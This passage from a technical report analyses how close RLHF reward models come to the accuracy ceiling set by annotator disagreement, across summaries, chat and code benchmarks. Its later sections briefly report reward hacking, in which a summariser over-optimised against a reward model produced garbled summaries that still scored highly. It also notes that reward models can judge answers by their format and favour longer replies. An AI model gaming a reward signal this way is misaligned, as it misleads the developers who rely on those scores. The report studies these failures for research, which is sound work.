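Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that every model in their committee opposed, about 7% of the total, since many of these were clear mistakes. They removed the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label, roughly another 8%, because both replies were often bad. They kept the other disputed pairs, which they regarded as differences of taste.

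They then trained Llama-3-8B on the cleaned data with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated its replies at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. This result beat all ten alternatives, including one that removed or reversed the 10% of labels with the least support from models trained on Anthropic's own data. The researchers suspect that those models had learned the dataset's errors.

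The cleaned data may also have moved the model towards GPT-4's preferences, which would raise its scores from a GPT-4o judge. Another reported gain, from 72% to 83% accuracy at predicting preferences, is harder to interpret because each model was evaluated on the test set from its own version of the data. If the original model matched 20% of the labels that the researchers later reversed and 45% of those they removed, cleaning the test set alone would raise its accuracy from 72% to about 79%.

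In the largest curation project, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set under strict rules. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong and searched the unchecked data for similar ones. Language models labelled the pairs this search found, using the most similar human-checked examples as a guide. The researchers ran this cycle eight times, then used a fully automatic stage to process the remaining millions of pairs.

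In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the first reward model, while adding curated pairs did. Random errors should largely average out over 12 million pairs, so the uncurated pairs may have taught the model nothing new, or their errors may have been correlated, which is likely if language models with similar biases wrote many of the labels. Stiennon and colleagues used trained annotators, whose errors were probably more independent, which would explain why weak labels helped them and not Skywork.

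The kind of checking mattered as much as who did it. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues also compared three ways for people to check labels:

| What the human annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No human check (first model) | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
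| Also search engines, code execution and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first gain could be noise, because the researchers used a different set of pairs for each method and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points. People who saw only the two replies therefore added little measurable improvement. The large gain came when people could look up a fact or run a program, which gave them information the original annotators may have lacked.

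When the researchers reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, the largest model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. More than half of the original labels on those pairs were therefore probably wrong by the benchmarks' standard. If a developer can identify a set of labels that are wrong 80% of the time, reversing them produces labels that are right 80% of the time.

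## How close do reward models come to the limit in each domain?

Most of the accuracy that reward models lose on summaries and chat replies is due to disagreement among annotators. For code, most of the loss comes from the models' own mistakes, at least in tests from 2024 and 2025. But researchers report accuracy on two kinds of test, and annotator disagreement limits the score on only one.

### Human labels and checked answers

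Some tests use human labels that the developers held back from training, so the accuracy ceiling applies.

Other tests use pairs in which someone has checked which answer is correct. Wang and colleagues write that, for the chat questions in RM-Bench, researchers took a good reply from GPT-4o, put an error into a copy (sometimes by changing a single word) and had people confirm which version was correct. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics or coding. The ceiling from annotator agreement doesn't apply to these tests, because a model that always recognised the correct answer would score 100% unless the check itself was wrong.

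Suppose a reward model picks the better reply 95% of the time, and annotators reverse a quarter of the labels at random. The model will match 72.5% of the human labels (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25). The same model can therefore score over 90% on checked answers and about 70% on human labels.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model from 2024, has an even wider gap. It scored 95.7% on RM-Bench's safety pairs, but only 61.7% and 62.9% on two subsets of human preferences in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Noise alone probably doesn't explain this, because it would have to reverse about 37% of the human labels, and two annotators who each made errors at that rate would agree only 53% of the time. The safety pairs must also be easier to tell apart than most pairs of replies. On RM-Bench's code pairs, the same model scored 54.5%, hardly better than guessing.

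A high score on checked answers can be misleading. By 2025 the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, but Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmark's correct maths answers appear in a box and its incorrect ones after a heading. A reward model could therefore learn to choose the correct answers by their format, without assessing the maths.

A higher benchmark score does not guarantee a more useful reward model. The HelpSteer3 team trained one reward model on English requests (general, STEM and code) and another on multilingual requests. The English one scored lower on RM-Bench, at 79.9% against 82.4%. But when the team used each to train the same chat model, the chat model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. A language model judges the replies on Arena Hard and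 may share some of the English reward model's biases, so the difference could be smaller for human readers.

### Summaries

Stiennon and colleagues compared their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model with annotators on four sets of summary pairs. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so the reward model couldn't score well by recognising which model usually wrote better summaries.

| Source of both summaries | Two annotators agree | Implied ceiling | Majority of other annotators matches an annotator | Reward model matches an annotator |
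|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, 1.3B model | 68.6% | 69–80% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B model | 70.8% | 71–82% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Reddit posts, 6.7B model after RLHF | 60.4% | 60–73% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| News articles, 6.7B model | 66.9% | 67–79% | 74.5% | 66.5% |

The reward model came within about two points of the agreement rate on every set, including the news articles, although it was trained only on summaries of Reddit posts. The agreement rate is only a lower bound on the limit, however, and the votes of other annotators suggest that the limit is higher, so the model may not have reached it.

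On the first set, the majority vote of at least three other annotators matched an annotator's choice 74.4% of the time. The ceiling is the best accuracy any prediction method could reach, so it must be at least that high. If every pair had the same flip rate, the ceiling would be 80% and a vote of three would match an annotator on 74.4% of pairs, as observed. If all the disagreement came from evenly split pairs, the vote would match only 68.6%. The reward model's 70.8% was therefore probably between four and ten points below the ceiling. This estimate is rough because the 74.4% has a standard error of two points and some panels had more than three members.

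Part of the shortfall came from a bias towards length. Annotators made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other annotators then compared the two versions. The reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for people. When the improved version was shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

The appendix gives slightly different figures, with a gap of 10 points on shorter edits instead of 14. It also shows that the model did as well as people when the better version was longer (89.2% against 88.6%). Both favoured the improved version more often when it was longer, people by 12 points and the model by 23. Some of the shorter edits may have been smaller improvements, but random label noise can't explain why the model did so much worse than people only when the better version was shorter.

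The same reward model was very accurate when the answer was obvious to any careful reader. In 97.2% of cases, it scored the original summary above a copy with the people's roles swapped. But it was right only 58.4% of the time when choosing between a post's title and the same title written twice. A smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters was right 84.6% of the time on that test, so a larger reward model isn't better at everything.

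Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. If those gains continued, going from 70.8% to a ceiling of 80% would take more than 20 million comparisons, or a model over 30 times larger. It would actually take more, because gains have to shrink as a model approaches its ceiling.

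A later model scored somewhat higher. Meta trained reward models for its Llama 2 chat assistant on over a million of its own comparisons and several public datasets. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its helpfulness model matched 75.5% of the labels in OpenAI's summary dataset. Annotators agreed 72% of the time on that dataset's training pairs. If the test pairs were similar, the model agreed with annotators more often than they agreed with each other.

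### Chat replies

For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons would be 72% accurate. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one point, much as it did for summaries, and doubling the parameters adds half a point.

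Anthropic's 63% agreement rate compares annotators with researchers rather than with each other, so we can't use it to estimate a range for this ceiling. We can instead use a model's accuracy to infer the minimum agreement between annotators. A model that matches 72% of the labels shows that the ceiling is at least 72%, which requires annotators to agree with each other on at least 60% of pairs.

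Other models trained partly or wholly on Anthropic's data had similar accuracy. Meta's helpfulness model matched 72.0% of the helpfulness labels, its safety model matched 74.7% of the harmlessness labels, and Yeh and colleagues' model matched 72% of the dataset's labels. Perhaps the limit isn't much higher than this, or perhaps all these models had the same weakness, such as failing to detect factual errors that most annotators caught.

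Meta's helpfulness model also matched 80.0% of the labels in SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes, far above the 52% limit that Cleanlab's flags would imply.

A reward model's scores can be good predictors of its accuracy. Bai and colleagues grouped test pairs by score difference and compared the win probability from the Bradley–Terry formula with how often annotators chose the higher-scoring reply. The predictions were very accurate for models trained only on helpfulness. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied.

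A well-calibrated model can still be far below the ceiling. Suppose annotators choose the longer reply 60% of the time, and a model predicts their choices from length alone. If it always gives the longer reply a 60% chance of being chosen, it is perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy is only 60%, even if the ceiling is 85%. A model can also be well calibrated on average without distinguishing disputed pairs from clear ones. The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* were about equally confident on both.

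Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's accuracy on pairs of high-scoring replies fell further as they raised the score threshold. They responded by collecting new comparisons about once a week from their latest chat models, so that the reward model would see more good replies. This helps if good replies were too rare in the training data, but not if annotators disagree about which good reply is better.

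Reward models may become less accurate after RLHF partly because annotators agree less often. On OpenAI's summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, reward model accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.3% after RLHF had improved the summaries, and annotator agreement fell from 70.8% to 60.4%. The 60.4% figure has a standard error of six points, so the size of the fall in agreement is uncertain.

Held-out accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a reward model judges outputs unlike those in the test. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser too hard against an early reward model, the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. One high-scoring summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of their data and used one to train a chat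 assistant. The two models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores.

#### Accuracy by strength of preference

Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on its own kind of test pair.

| Annotator's preference for the chosen reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
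|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

An unsure annotator is close to guessing, and no model can reliably predict guesses. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many hard-to-judge pairs the test contains, so the lowest accuracies do not necessarily mean that the reward model failed.

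The 94.3% for safety fits the idea that harmful replies are often easy to tell from harmless ones. But only 18% of Meta's safety pairs contained one safe and one unsafe reply. Both replies were safe in 47% of the pairs and unsafe in 35%, which helps explain why overall accuracy on safety was barely higher than on helpfulness.

*Llama 2* notes that annotators also agreed more often when the replies were more distinct, but that alone doesn't give a ceiling for each row. If Meta's annotators agreed as often overall as those in the Peking University study by Dai and colleagues, the ceilings would be 69–81% for helpfulness and 67–79% for safety. Both of Meta's averages are below those ranges. The comparison probably makes Meta's models look slightly further from the limit than they are, because the pairs that annotators were unsure about would lower the real ceilings.

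Meta's own results also suggest room for improvement. Accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data and used larger models. They gained some more on distinct pairs by adding a margin, m, to the training loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin is larger when the annotator's preference is stronger. With a margin of 1, a preferred reply that scores one point higher than the other has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tie without the margin, instead of 0.31. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the annotator saw a big difference.

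### Code

CodePrefBench used tests to determine which of two programs was correct, so the limit on a judge's score for correctness was its ability rather than label noise. The best language model that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, chose the correct program 68.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the majority of three developers. Untrained models with 12 billion parameters or fewer scored about 50%. Some of the developers' advantage may have come from trying out the programs, which the models couldn't do.

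Comments in the code made the smaller models worse at spotting wrong programs. Liu and colleagues trained several of these models to compare code without comments. When they restored the comments for testing, one model's accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and another's from 59.5% to 53.3%. The researchers suspect that comments written by a language model make faulty code look good, much as an assertive tone led crowdworkers to miss factual errors.

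Models did better than developers on the other two questions with known answers. Mistral Large 2 scored 81.2% on efficiency and 99.5% on security, while developers scored 74.9% and 59.7%. The security score leaves almost no room for improvement on this benchmark, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was undecided on more than half of the security pairs, much like the developers.

The ceiling applies again to the pairs where developers chose the program they would use, because those labels are human. Liu and colleagues kept only the 47% of pairs without conflicting choices. If all three developers agreed on every kept pair and disagreed on every dropped one, the ceiling for the kept pairs is between 81% and 97%. The lower figure assumes that developers in general were either unanimous or evenly split on every original pair, so some panels of three agreed by chance. The best model scored 71.7%, with a standard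 error of nearly four points, so it was probably well below the ceiling here too.

#### Results from 2025

The HelpSteer3 project reports RM-Bench scores by domain. Wang and colleagues trained both conventional reward models and generative ones, which write a critique of a reply before scoring it. They averaged the scores from 32 separate critiques.

| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
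|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer3, English data | 75.4% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 90.4% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data | 86.2% | 82.4% | 66.8% | 94.1% |
| HelpSteer3, English data, 32 critiques | 73.6% | 93.5% | 77.8% | 91.4% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data, 32 critiques | 76.3% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 93.5% |

With the same English training data, critiques raised accuracy by about nine points on both maths and code, where a model can work through an answer step by step. They made little difference to safety and slightly lowered the score on chat. The labels hadn't changed, so label noise can't explain the conventional model's lower accuracy on code. The generative models also started from a different language model, trained to reason before answering, which may account for some of the gain. Each critique takes more than 100 times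 as much computing as a conventional score, so developers can't easily use this method during RLHF.

The improvement was larger on JudgeBench's coding questions, from 66.7% to 88.1%. However, the published scores are all consistent with a test of only 42 pairs, which would give the 88.1% a standard error of five points. On general knowledge, which depends more on recalling facts than on reasoning, the score fell from 70.8% to 66.9%.

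Training on human preferences about code wasn't enough to make a reward model good at judging whether code is correct. A conventional model trained only on HelpSteer3's code pairs scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions and 54.8% on JudgeBench's, lower than the model trained on all the English data. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their annotators also considered comments and coding style, while both benchmarks measure only correctness.

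The bias towards length also persisted in 2025. The English model scored a concise correct reply above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong reply was longer. The multilingual model's rate fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the bias depends on the training data and developers can reduce it.

Capability was therefore still the main limit on code in 2025, although the gap had narrowed. Models have since become much better at programming, so judges built on 2026 models have probably narrowed it further. Errors in the tests will matter more as the gap closes, because a judge gets no credit for recognising a correct program that the tests reject. RM-Bench and JudgeBench take their code from short exercises and programming contests, so a high score on them may not carry over to changes in a large project.

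### The limits side by side

The table compares the best accuracy in each domain with the ceiling. For chat replies, the agreement rates come from the Peking University studies and *RMB*, but the accuracies are for Anthropic's labels, so those two rows are only a rough guide. On Reddit summaries, the best model missed 24.5% of the labels. Even with the highest possible ceiling, disagreement among annotators accounts for at least 17 of those percentage points.

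| Domain and labels | Agreement | Implied ceiling | Best accuracy | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, annotators' choice | 72% | 72–83% | 75.5% | Mostly disagreement, plus a bias towards length |
| News summaries, annotators' choice | 66.9% | 67–79% | 66.5% | Mostly disagreement, plus a lack of news in the training data |
| Chat replies, helpfulness | 62–70% | 62–82% | 72.0% | Probably disagreement |
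| Chat replies, harmlessness | 61–86% | 61–92% | 74.7% | Unclear, because it depends on the mix of pairs |
| Code, developers' choice | About 65% before filtering | 81–97% after filtering | 71.7% | The model's ability to predict developers' tastes |
| Code, correctness according to tests | Not relevant | Near 100% if the tests are sound | 79.0% on RM-Bench, 88.1% on JudgeBench | The model's ability to find bugs |
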